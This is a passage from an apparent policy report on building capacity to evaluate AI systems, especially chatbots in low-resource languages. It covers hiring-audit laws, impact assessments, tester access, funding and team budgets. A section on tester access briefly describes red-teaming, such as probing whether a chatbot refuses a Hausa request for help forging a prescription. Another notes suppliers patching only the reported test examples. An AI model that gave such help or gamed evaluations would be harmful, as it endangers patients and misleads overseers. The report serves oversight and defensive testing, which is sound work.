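Reports often leave out such details. New York City requires some employers to publish audits of their hiring software, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 they could find. In 86% of the audits, they couldn't identify when the employer had started using the tool, and in 62% they couldn't identify which jobs it was for. Without version numbers, they also struggled to tell whether a change in results between 2023 and 2024 came from a change in the tool.

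Some employers and auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. The researchers recommend a public archive run by the enforcement agency, a permanent web address for every audit, and machine-readable files. Evaluators can do the last two without waiting for a law.

### Warning the developer and withholding questions

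If an evaluator finds that a clinic's chatbot gives a dangerous answer, they should tell the clinic immediately instead of saving it for the report. The clinic can switch off the chatbot the same day, while the supplier may need weeks to correct it.

It makes sense to warn the supplier or developer before publication if the report would show readers how to get harmful help or expose someone's personal data. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish whether or not it has finished. Without a fixed date, the company could delay publication indefinitely. If the finding is something nobody can exploit, such as less complete answers in Hausa than in English, a week or two is usually enough for the company to point out factual errors.

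The evaluator should save the evidence before sending any warning and hold back some similar questions for a retest. If the chatbot asks for the baby's age on the retest when a parent writes "fever" but not when the parent writes that the baby feels hot, the supplier has corrected the reported examples without fixing the underlying fault. Warning an institution early can do harm if it is likely to delete records or punish sources.

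Some questions should stay private because developers might train their models on them, they would help someone cause harm, or they came from real patients. Since readers can't check these questions themselves, the evaluator can publish a random sample, let an independent reviewer read the rest, and publish a digital fingerprint of the full set. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one word does, so the evaluator can't swap the questions later without being detected. Questions sent through a developer interface still reach the company that runs it, so the evaluator should check that the company won't use them for training.

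### Laws that require an assessment

| Duty | Who must act | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers that use high-risk AI | Before first use, a description of who the system may harm, how people will oversee it and how complaints will work | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 |
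| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal institutions that automate decisions | A questionnaire, with the final results published before launch | In force since April 2019 |
| Council of Europe's HUDERIA method | Nobody, unless a government makes it compulsory | Analysis of the context, consultation with people affected, assessment of the harms and a plan to reduce them | Available since November 2024 |
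| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion | A yearly independent bias audit, a public summary and notices to candidates | In force since July 2023 |

The EU assessment was due to apply from August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring and welfare, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital rights groups, systems on the market before the new date may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them, while public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A welfare office that buys a fraud model in 2027 might therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

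The amendments also let an institution refer to its data protection assessment if it already covers the same point. This could avoid duplication, but EDRi worries that institutions will skip the wider rights assessment altogether. For example, a data protection assessment of Amsterdam's welfare model might concentrate on whether the city stored bank statements securely. A rights assessment should also cover how long innocent applicants would wait for money while investigators checked them.

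HUDERIA is a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, designed it to help governments carry out its treaty on AI, but they may use another method. The clinic could use HUDERIA's steps, but a patient couldn't sue the clinic for ignoring them.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers place a system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. An institution that scores at least 80% on the questions about reducing risk gets a 15% deduction from its risk score, so a system with 55% of the possible risk points can drop from level three to level two. Because the institution answers the questions itself, optimistic answers can reduce its duties.

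Some outside checks limit this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a requirement to test the data and model for accuracy and bias before use and, for systems at level two or above, to publish a peer review before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires institutions to update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

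An immigration and refugee lawyer uses the published assessments to understand systems that affect clients' cases, including whether clients can legally work, according to an article republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to its *CIMM* (2023). This is evidence that the duty produces useful documents, but not that it has made any decision fairer.

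### What happened in New York

New York City's law requires auditors to compare selection rates by sex and race. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's rate divided by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8, the warning level in US guidelines. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

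Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of these employers had no jobs the law could have covered. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, the students found 14 audits (5%) and 12 notices (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this definition, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

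New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

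Enforcement may now get stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an enforcement agency with a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities. WilmerHale is a law firm that defends companies in such cases, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they would matter to an employer only if it expected the city to impose them.

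The law led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools, because a recruiter reading résumés quickly may be biased too. For employers that kept their tools, the published audits are too incomplete to show whether hiring became fairer.

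### How an audit can miss bias

Applicants often don't state their sex or race. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, along with 100 people who leave the question about sex blank. If 100 of the men and 90 of the women advance, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.9. If the other 100 applicants were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 100 of them advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27.

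Those extremes are unlikely, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked sex or race data for some applicants. In audits that reported how many applicants lacked these data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption. If those applicants resembled the others in sex and race, the figure was still 28%. Even without allowing for missing data, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

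The choice of threshold can also hide bias. For tools that score candidates, the law bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever pass mark the employer uses. In the earlier example of job interviews, the two accents had average scores of 7.4 and 7.0. With equal numbers in each group, the ratio would be about 0.77 at the median, 0.97 at a pass mark of 5 and 0.66 at a pass mark of 8. The published ratio would therefore overstate the gap for an employer with a pass mark of 5 and understate it for one with a pass mark of 8.

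The law lets auditors combine records from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Auditors may also use invented test data when real records are scarce. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the results could not show anything about how the tool treats real people.

### Access for outside researchers

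A company's terms of service may forbid things that testers have to do, such as trying to bypass safeguards or sending thousands of automated questions. If a tester asks in Hausa how to forge a prescription, to see whether the chatbot refuses, automated monitoring may be unable to tell the tester from a forger. The company can close the account, and the tester may also worry about being sued.

Bhatia and colleagues support safe harbours for good-faith testing, like those some software companies offer security researchers. Under a safe harbour, a company promises not to sue or suspend testers who follow stated rules, such as protecting personal data and reporting serious flaws. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, so a law would protect testers more reliably. Legislators would have to define good faith narrowly enough to exclude criminals who claim to be doing research.

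Some companies run access programmes for outside researchers. Bhatia and colleagues consider these programmes useful but point out that the company chooses its own evaluators. A researcher who hopes to be chosen again may soften their criticism. The access agreement should therefore let researchers publish without the company's approval, but give the company time to comment.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data may apply through a national regulator for internal data on risks to society. A separate rule gives researchers access to data that is already public on the platform. In December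 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

A researcher could use the law to study how a large platform's recommendations spread false health advice. The law wouldn't cover the clinic's chatbot, which is far too small, and it gives no general right to inspect AI models.

### The New Delhi commitments

Voluntary promises can cover companies and countries that these laws don't reach. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments alongside the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

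The first commitment is to produce evidence on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills. The second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is to work together to test systems in different languages and cultures. This includes developing tools and benchmarks for underrepresented languages, according to The Sunday Guardian. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes that at the launch the minister mentioned two commitments and then described four, with some repetition.

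A company could plausibly keep the second promise by helping to build a benchmark, without publishing how well its own chatbot works in Hausa. The commitments are also voluntary, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes, so a company could break the promise without a penalty.

The commitments do not seem to have led to much published testing so far. OpenAI's Indian benchmark, IndQA, came out the year before they were made. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all five American signatories, published guidance on multilingual testing in 2026, but it covers weapons and cyberattacks rather than everyday uses such as health advice. One way to measure progress is to repeat the count by Microsoft's researchers in India, who found no reported multilingual test for 35% of model releases. If the share is about the same for models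 released since the summit, the commitments have probably changed little.

Bhatia and colleagues call the commitments a "massive step forward" but warn that they could become a box-checking exercise. A company could translate an English exam into 40 languages, average the scores and announce that it had tested its model in all of them. To make that harder, signatories could agree to publish separate results for each language, report how many speakers checked the questions, and let outsiders repeat the tests.

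A voluntary commitment is weakest when the results would embarrass the company, which is when the public most needs to see them. There is still a good case for voluntary commitments. Nine developers signed this one at a single summit, while the EU's binding assessment won't apply until late 2027. A ministry can also make a commitment binding by writing the same tests into its purchase contracts. And New York's experience suggests that a legal duty may achieve little if nobody enforces it.

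Developers have continued to make such promises. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House safety plan that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. How much those audits protect the public will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors are allowed to test and publish.

### When an audit becomes cover

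A weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because people may stop looking for problems. Some of the New York reports could have misled readers in this way. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result green although the audit had used only test data. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor labelled tools as having "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

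A test that almost every tool passes gives a buyer little information. Suppose half the hiring tools on the market are biased, and an audit passes every fair tool and 95% of the biased ones. A tool that passes then has about a 51% chance of being fair, up from 50%. An employer may still buy the tool with more confidence because it passed, and a rejected applicant who complains of bias may have to argue against an official-looking document.

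The incentives also favour weak audits. Under New York's law, the employer hires the auditor, so an auditor who finds fault risks losing the next contract. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. It could also require companies to register each audit before it begins, so they can't drop one after seeing bad results and hire a more lenient auditor.

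## Building the capacity to evaluate

A regulator can assign auditors at random only if it has several competent ones to choose from. In most places, few people can test a chatbot in the local language, read a contract and calculate an error rate. Building such a team costs less than governments might expect, but keeping it together and independent is harder.

### What a small team needs

The clinic's evaluator needs six kinds of expertise, though not six full-time staff. A doctor decides what makes an answer dangerous, and Hausa speakers write the questions and grade the answers. A statistician works out how many questions the test needs, preferably before anyone writes them. An engineer sends the questions to the chatbot and stores every answer. A lawyer checks privacy law and the supplier's terms of service. A community health worker, or someone else patients already trust, finds out what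 goes wrong for them.

A project leader and a coordinator can do most of the work, with an engineer for part of the time and a few days each from the others. Inexperienced teams tend to leave out the coordinator. In the Samiksha pilot, Hamna and colleagues found that workers used to recording and translating speech struggled at first to invent health questions. Coordinators gave them examples and individual tutoring, and watched for questions that sounded as if they came from a textbook. Graders became more willing to criticise answers once they understood that nobody was testing them.

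Partner organisations can't do all the work an evaluation needs. The five in the pilot had time for a few one-hour sessions, but not for writing model answers or applying a detailed marking scheme.

### The order in which to build it

A new team should start by repeating a published test on a model whose score is already public. If the team gets 61% where the published score is 70%, finding the reason will teach it a lot about settings, scoring and version numbers. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because nobody is waiting for the result.

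Next, the team can adapt a test. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 report by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how Indian evaluators adapted BBQ, an American test for social bias that leaves out caste. Before they could test a model, they had to review the question templates by hand, remove some, add others, and have people check that the templates made sense in India. They then had to machine-translate the templates into seven languages, have human translators check the translations, and develop new measures.

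After that, the team can write its own test. The Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and people affected by abuse to write roughly 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. They adapted some from an existing safety benchmark, wrote others from scratch, and learned in the process where the benchmark didn't fit India.

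An audit of a deployment comes fourth because it adds legal work, negotiations over access and the risk of harming real people. A field study comes last because it needs all of these skills plus ethics approval, a comparison group and months of follow-up.

Some teams have good reasons to change the order. The reporters who investigated Telangana's food cards needed court papers and interviews far more than a benchmark, and a legal aid group could start the same way. If a welfare office is already cutting off the wrong families, a team has little reason to spend a year practising on multiple-choice questions first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that, when resources are limited, France's evaluation institute recommends setting priorities according to the decision at stake, then using light tests to see whether closer study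 is worthwhile.

### Three open tools

Free software can save a team from writing its own programs to send questions and record answers. Inspect, Moonshot and Weval suit different users.

| Tool | What it does | What a team still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs tests on many models, including conversations and agents, and records the results | Someone who can program in Python |
| Moonshot | Combines benchmarks with red-teaming | Paid access to a model, and some code to connect the team's own application |
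| Weval | Lets communities write and share tests of what they consider a good answer | Local experts to write the criteria and check the marking |

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. It comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI, and can use an AI model to grade answers. Inspect is probably the best choice for a team with an engineer. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* warns that large-scale testing also needs supporting infrastructure, such as somewhere safe to run untrusted code. A team that sends a few thousand questions to a chatbot can do without most of this infrastructure.

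Moonshot is a testing tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. According to the foundation, users need only an access key to test a model from a major provider, but they need a small program called a connector to test an application on their own server. The clinic would need a connector to test its finished chatbot rather than the underlying model. A newer version from Singapore's IMDA fits into the automatic checks that companies run when they change their software, which makes it more useful to the clinic's supplier than to an outside evaluator.

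The Collective Intelligence Project built Weval for people who know what a good answer looks like but may not know how to program, and compares it to Wikipedia. Tests on Weval are called blueprints. According to Weval, contributors put any blueprints they add to the public collection in the public domain, so a clinic in Niger could reuse one from Nigeria without asking permission. As with any public test, an evaluator should keep some questions private.

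None of these tools can detect that a Hausa translation sounds odd or that nobody thought to ask about a baby with a fever. They also can't give an evaluator access to a welfare office's records.

### Where the money goes

Samiksha's pilot paid workers 10 rupees to write or adapt a question and 20 rupees to evaluate a response. Suppose a team in India collects 800 questions in one language, gets answers from three models and has three people grade each answer. At those rates, writing costs 800 × 10, or 8,000 rupees, and grading costs 800 × 3 × 3 × 20, or 144,000 rupees. Total task pay is 152,000 rupees, or about $1,700 at an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar.

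The other costs below are illustrative estimates for a six-month project, with assumed Indian salaries.

| Item | Basis | Rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Task pay | 800 questions and 7,200 gradings | 152,000 |
| Model use | About $100, including an AI judge and repeat runs | 9,000 |
| Project leader | 6 months at 150,000 | 900,000 |
| Coordinator | 6 months at 70,000 | 420,000 |
| Engineer | 2 months at 150,000 | 300,000 |
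| Statistician | 1 month at 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Doctors | 100 hours at 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Partner organisations | Five payments of 25,000 | 125,000 |
| Legal advice, ethics review and travel | Lump sum | 150,000 |
| **Total** | | **2,406,000** |

The total is about $26,700. The leader, coordinator, engineer and statistician account for 74% of it, task pay for 6% and model use for less than 1%. Replacing the human graders with an AI judge would save only 6% of the budget, and in the pilot AI judges hardly agreed with people about individual answers. The saving matters more in a large project. The later version of Samiksha used 150,000 human assessments, which would cost 3 million rupees at the pilot's rates.

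The calculation treats all the marks for one answer as a single task, which pays 20 rupees. A grader who takes five minutes to read an answer, mark it on four criteria and record the reasons would earn 240 rupees an hour, but only 120 if it takes ten minutes. The team should time a few people first and then set a rate that gives graders a fair hourly wage. Asking graders to compare the models' answers in pairs as well would add 7,200 tasks and 144,000 rupees.

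Running the models is cheap because the test is short. If each question with its instructions takes 300 tokens and each answer takes 800, the 2,400 answers would use about 2.6 million tokens. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's September 2026 prices as $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens, so the whole set would cost about $9. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) estimates that an AI judge typically adds about 60% to the tokens, which would bring the cost to about $14. It would still be low with more expensive models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports spending about $130 on 52 million tokens, mostly to test six commercial models.

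Agents can cost far more to evaluate because they work through many steps. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), long research and programming tasks cost an average of $3.90 each with the cheapest model and $89.90 with the most expensive. A hundred such tasks would cost $390 to $8,990, depending on the model.

Adding a second language to the 800-question test would cost about a third as much as the first. It would need new questions, graders, doctors and a coordinator, but could share the leader, engineer and statistician if they had time. Repeating the test a year later with the same questions would cost about 443,000 rupees, or 18% of the original budget, including one month of the leader's time and two of the coordinator's, but few grants set aside money for this.

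### Unequal capacity

Government budgets for this work vary widely. Dias reports initial allocations for AI trust and safety of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. In 2025, the US allocated $82 million to its AI safety institute, the UK $65 million, the EU $51 million and Canada $36.5 million. The figures may not cover the same activities or periods, and a dollar pays for more work in India. Under the budget above, India's $2 million would cover about 75 single-language tests, though it presumably has to pay for much else.

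Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia, and many considered the lack of computing power a major obstacle. About 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States, and renting chips from Google can cost $500 to $64,000 a month. One well-known evaluation, Stanford's HELM, tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. Access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and running the open ones took about 19,500 hours of chip time.

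Computing power is an obstacle for a team that wants to compare dozens of models or run large ones itself. It should matter much less for a local test of three chatbots, where salaries make up most of the cost. Dias also describes a lack of training and a steady loss of skilled people to richer countries, and these problems may be harder to solve than a shortage of chips, which teams can rent.

Privacy law can add to the cost. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use an expensive technique that leaves personal data on local devices, because Kenyan law and other countries' rules restricted data transfers. Dias argues that removing names and other identifying details could have protected people equally well for much less money. That is doubtful for health records from a small village, where a few remaining details can identify a patient.

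### Who should house the team

The choice of institution affects whom the team can test and how freely it can publish.

| Home | Independence | Access | Skill | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Free of company funding, but answers to ministers | Good if companies cooperate or the law compels them | High if it can match company salaries | Has a public budget, but a new government can change its purpose |
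| University | Usually high, unless it relies on company grants | Mostly public products | Strong in statistics, often weaker in law | The institution lasts, but students leave |
| Civil society | Free to criticise governments, but dependent on donors | Close to affected people, far from internal systems | Knows the harms and languages, and may need to hire engineers | Often lives from grant to grant |
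| Journalists | High | Sources, leaks and information requests | Strong in investigation | Move on to other stories |
| Commercial auditor | Low when the client pays and can hire someone else | Often the best, because the client opens its systems | Strong in engineering and standards | Lasts while clients pay |
| Regional network | Depends on its members and donors | Through its members | Can share scarce experts | Needs a funded secretariat |

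A partnership can cover some of these weaknesses. For instance, a university could provide a statistician for a patients' group, and a newspaper could publish results that embarrass the ministry funding the university.

Singapore's government plays a central role in evaluating AI. In 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers, according to Dias. The testers worked on real applications in ten industries, and found that an acceptable error rate for a customer service chatbot would be far too high for a clinic. Singapore has also led joint tests with other governments and given away its software. But IMDA is also responsible for developing the country's technology industry, and because companies chose whether to join the pilot, the results provide little information about those that didn't.

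Kenya is a member of the main international network of government evaluators and took part in the joint tests, which included Swahili. This gives it some influence over how other governments test AI. However, Kenya's own medical device authority decided that Penda's AI tool was outside its remit, so a team that found a fault in a similar tool might struggle to find an agency with the power to act.

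India has its own AI safety institute, but much of the country's practical experience with evaluation is outside it. Karya has trained people to write and grade tests in many languages, Tattle has expertise in online abuse, and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has a centre for responsible AI. These groups are closer to users than a ministry would be, but they depend on grants and contracts, and nobody is required to respond to their findings.

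### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them. Dias points out that India and China have suitable institutions but are not members.

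The network's new name, in use by early 2026, leaves out the word "safety". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the members have refocused on the science behind evaluation. They agree, among other things, that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. They haven't agreed on what evaluators should put first when money is short. The UK is coordinating the network in 2026.

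The shift towards measurement could make the network more useful to a small team, which needs guidance on sound methods whatever it tests. But the members are governments with their own aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and will advocate for its own interests. An evaluator in Nairobi can use the network's methods without assuming that its priorities match Kenya's.

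### Networks in the Global South

Research groups outside the richest countries set up their own network at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch, where speakers called the network the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The network planned five projects for its first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for public purchasing, research on evaluation methods and the labour market, and tests of health information systems.

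The purchasing guidelines may be the most effective of the five, because a ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that has no published test results.

The network has 15 members, including Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The Global Center, another founding member, has a team of 13 and runs the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. The university says the hub aims to train more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries and to influence policy in at least two.

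Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, called the Global South network "timely but also late". Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that several safety networks were starting at once and urged them to coordinate. A 13-person organisation that joins four networks could spend much of its time in meetings.

### Who pays, and what they want

The largest announced sums are mostly not for evaluation. Current AI, an initiative for public-interest AI, began at the 2025 Paris summit with $400 million, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. That figure was an opening commitment for public-interest AI in general, so it doesn't show how much was spent on testing. The New Delhi summit promised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, but Research ICT Africa considers the summit's governance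 commitments "minimal and operationally thin".

In September 2026, 60 organisations set a goal of letting an estimated 3.4 billion more people use AI in their own language within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists benchmarks as one of four areas of work but gives no joint budget. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the partners have yet to settle how to govern the effort, although a secretariat will track what each has promised. The foundation has separately committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports. Spending 1% of that on independent tests would provide at least $10 million, more than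 the Indian and Brazilian allocations combined.

The sums that funders have already awarded tend to be smaller. A Gates Foundation programme that began in 2023 gave more than $7.5 million to 50 generative AI projects in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Global Center. The money, about $150,000 per project on average, was mainly for building and trying out applications. The Global Center led a network of experts that advised the projects on ethics and gathered evidence.

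Almost every funder has an interest in the result. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation signed the language commitment, so the coalition that measures progress includes companies whose models it may have to rate poorly. The Gates Foundation doesn't sell models, but it pays for many of the tools that need testing. Google commissioned the Global Center to design training for African data protection authorities. Meta's regional policy team commissioned a working group's report on AI governance, which the Global Center lists among its partnership projects. Both companies are subject to the rules these projects discuss. The hope of further commissions can discourage criticism, though the commissions don't show that either company influenced the work. The Partnership on AI is in a similar position, since staff from Apple, IBM and Microsoft sit on the committees that advised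 on its report.

Refusing all money from AI companies would leave many evaluation teams without funding. It is safer for several companies to pay into a fund that someone else controls, and for the companies to have no right to choose the questions or delay publication. Teams should publish their contracts and limit how much of their income comes from any one source. Free access to a company's models also makes teams dependent, because the company can withdraw it after a bad result. Teams should therefore budget to pay for access.

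### Shared tests or local ones

Shared tests spread the cost of engineering and make small countries' results harder for developers to dismiss. A company is more likely to fix a weakness that nine governments find than one that a single charity reports. But the countries that organise a test also tend to choose which risks it covers, and a test on copyright and violent crime may matter less in rural Malawi than one on childbirth advice. Pollard's article describes how, when a pregnant Malawian woman says her waters have broken, an AI system could mistranslate this as "thrown away water". A test translated from English would probably miss this error, because it comes from the local phrase.

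Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked at the Global South network's launch how anyone could extend careful community work to thousands of languages. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane works on 50. At the budget above, one local test in each of 2,000 languages would cost about $53 million, less than the UK allocated to its institute in 2025. Wages and travel would cost more in many places, and each test would cover only one subject. Even so, finding and training coordinators and graders for 2,000 languages might be harder than raising the money.

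It makes sense for countries to share the software, the sampling method, the reporting format and a small set of common questions, and leave the rest to local teams. A country with very little money should probably join a shared test first, on condition that its own people check the translations and can add questions. It can then reuse the software and the trained graders for a local test.

### Evaluation or better services

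Money for evaluation could also pay for care. At an assumed salary of 30,000 rupees a month, the 2.4 million rupees in the budget would employ an Indian nurse for more than six years. The choice has become harder as aid has shrunk. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reports that 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut development aid last year. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told Bishop that savings from AI can't make up for cuts in global health spending.

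A single clinic should almost never pay for a full evaluation. If it plans to spend 500,000 rupees on a chatbot, the evaluation would cost almost five times as much as the chatbot. The clinic should instead reuse another team's questions, check 60 answers itself and keep its nurse.

A ministry, by contrast, can save money by testing. If it plans to spend 60 million rupees on chatbots for every clinic, and a test costing 2.4 million has a 10% chance of revealing that they are too dangerous to use, the test saves an average of 6 million. It may also prevent injuries, which this calculation leaves out. But the ministry gets these benefits only if it would cancel the purchase after a bad result. If it wouldn't, perhaps because the minister has already announced the launch date, the money would be better spent on nurses' pay.

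A cheap test is often enough. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* found that organisations with limited resources try to learn just enough to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause. This approach is reasonable for a farming chatbot that can be corrected next week, but risky for a system that cuts off benefits or advises on a newborn's fever, where the harm may be permanent.

### How to tell whether capacity exists

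Funders often count the people they have trained or the reports they have paid for. These numbers are easy to collect, but they don't show whether a country keeps its capacity to evaluate AI systems. A country can train 20 researchers and lose most of them to foreign companies within two years.

A better check is to ask the team to repeat its last test on the current version of the chatbot a year after its grant ends. Someone who didn't work on the original test should run it from the written instructions. The team passes if it can still find its questions, contact its graders, pay for the model and explain any change in the score. It will probably fail if only one engineer ever understood the software, or if a company owned the questions. Setting aside the 18% for a repeat at the start of the grant makes the team much more likely to pass.

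An evaluation team's publication record is also informative. A team that has tested its funders' products several times and never published a result they disliked may have been lucky, or it may have learned to avoid tests likely to produce such results.

The last check is on the agency that receives the findings. It should have a named official, a deadline of perhaps 60 days and a duty to publish a reply that states what it will change or why it won't. An outsider can test this by looking for replies to the team's three most serious findings. If the health ministry never answered the warning about feverish babies, training more evaluators won't help until someone has the power to require a reply.
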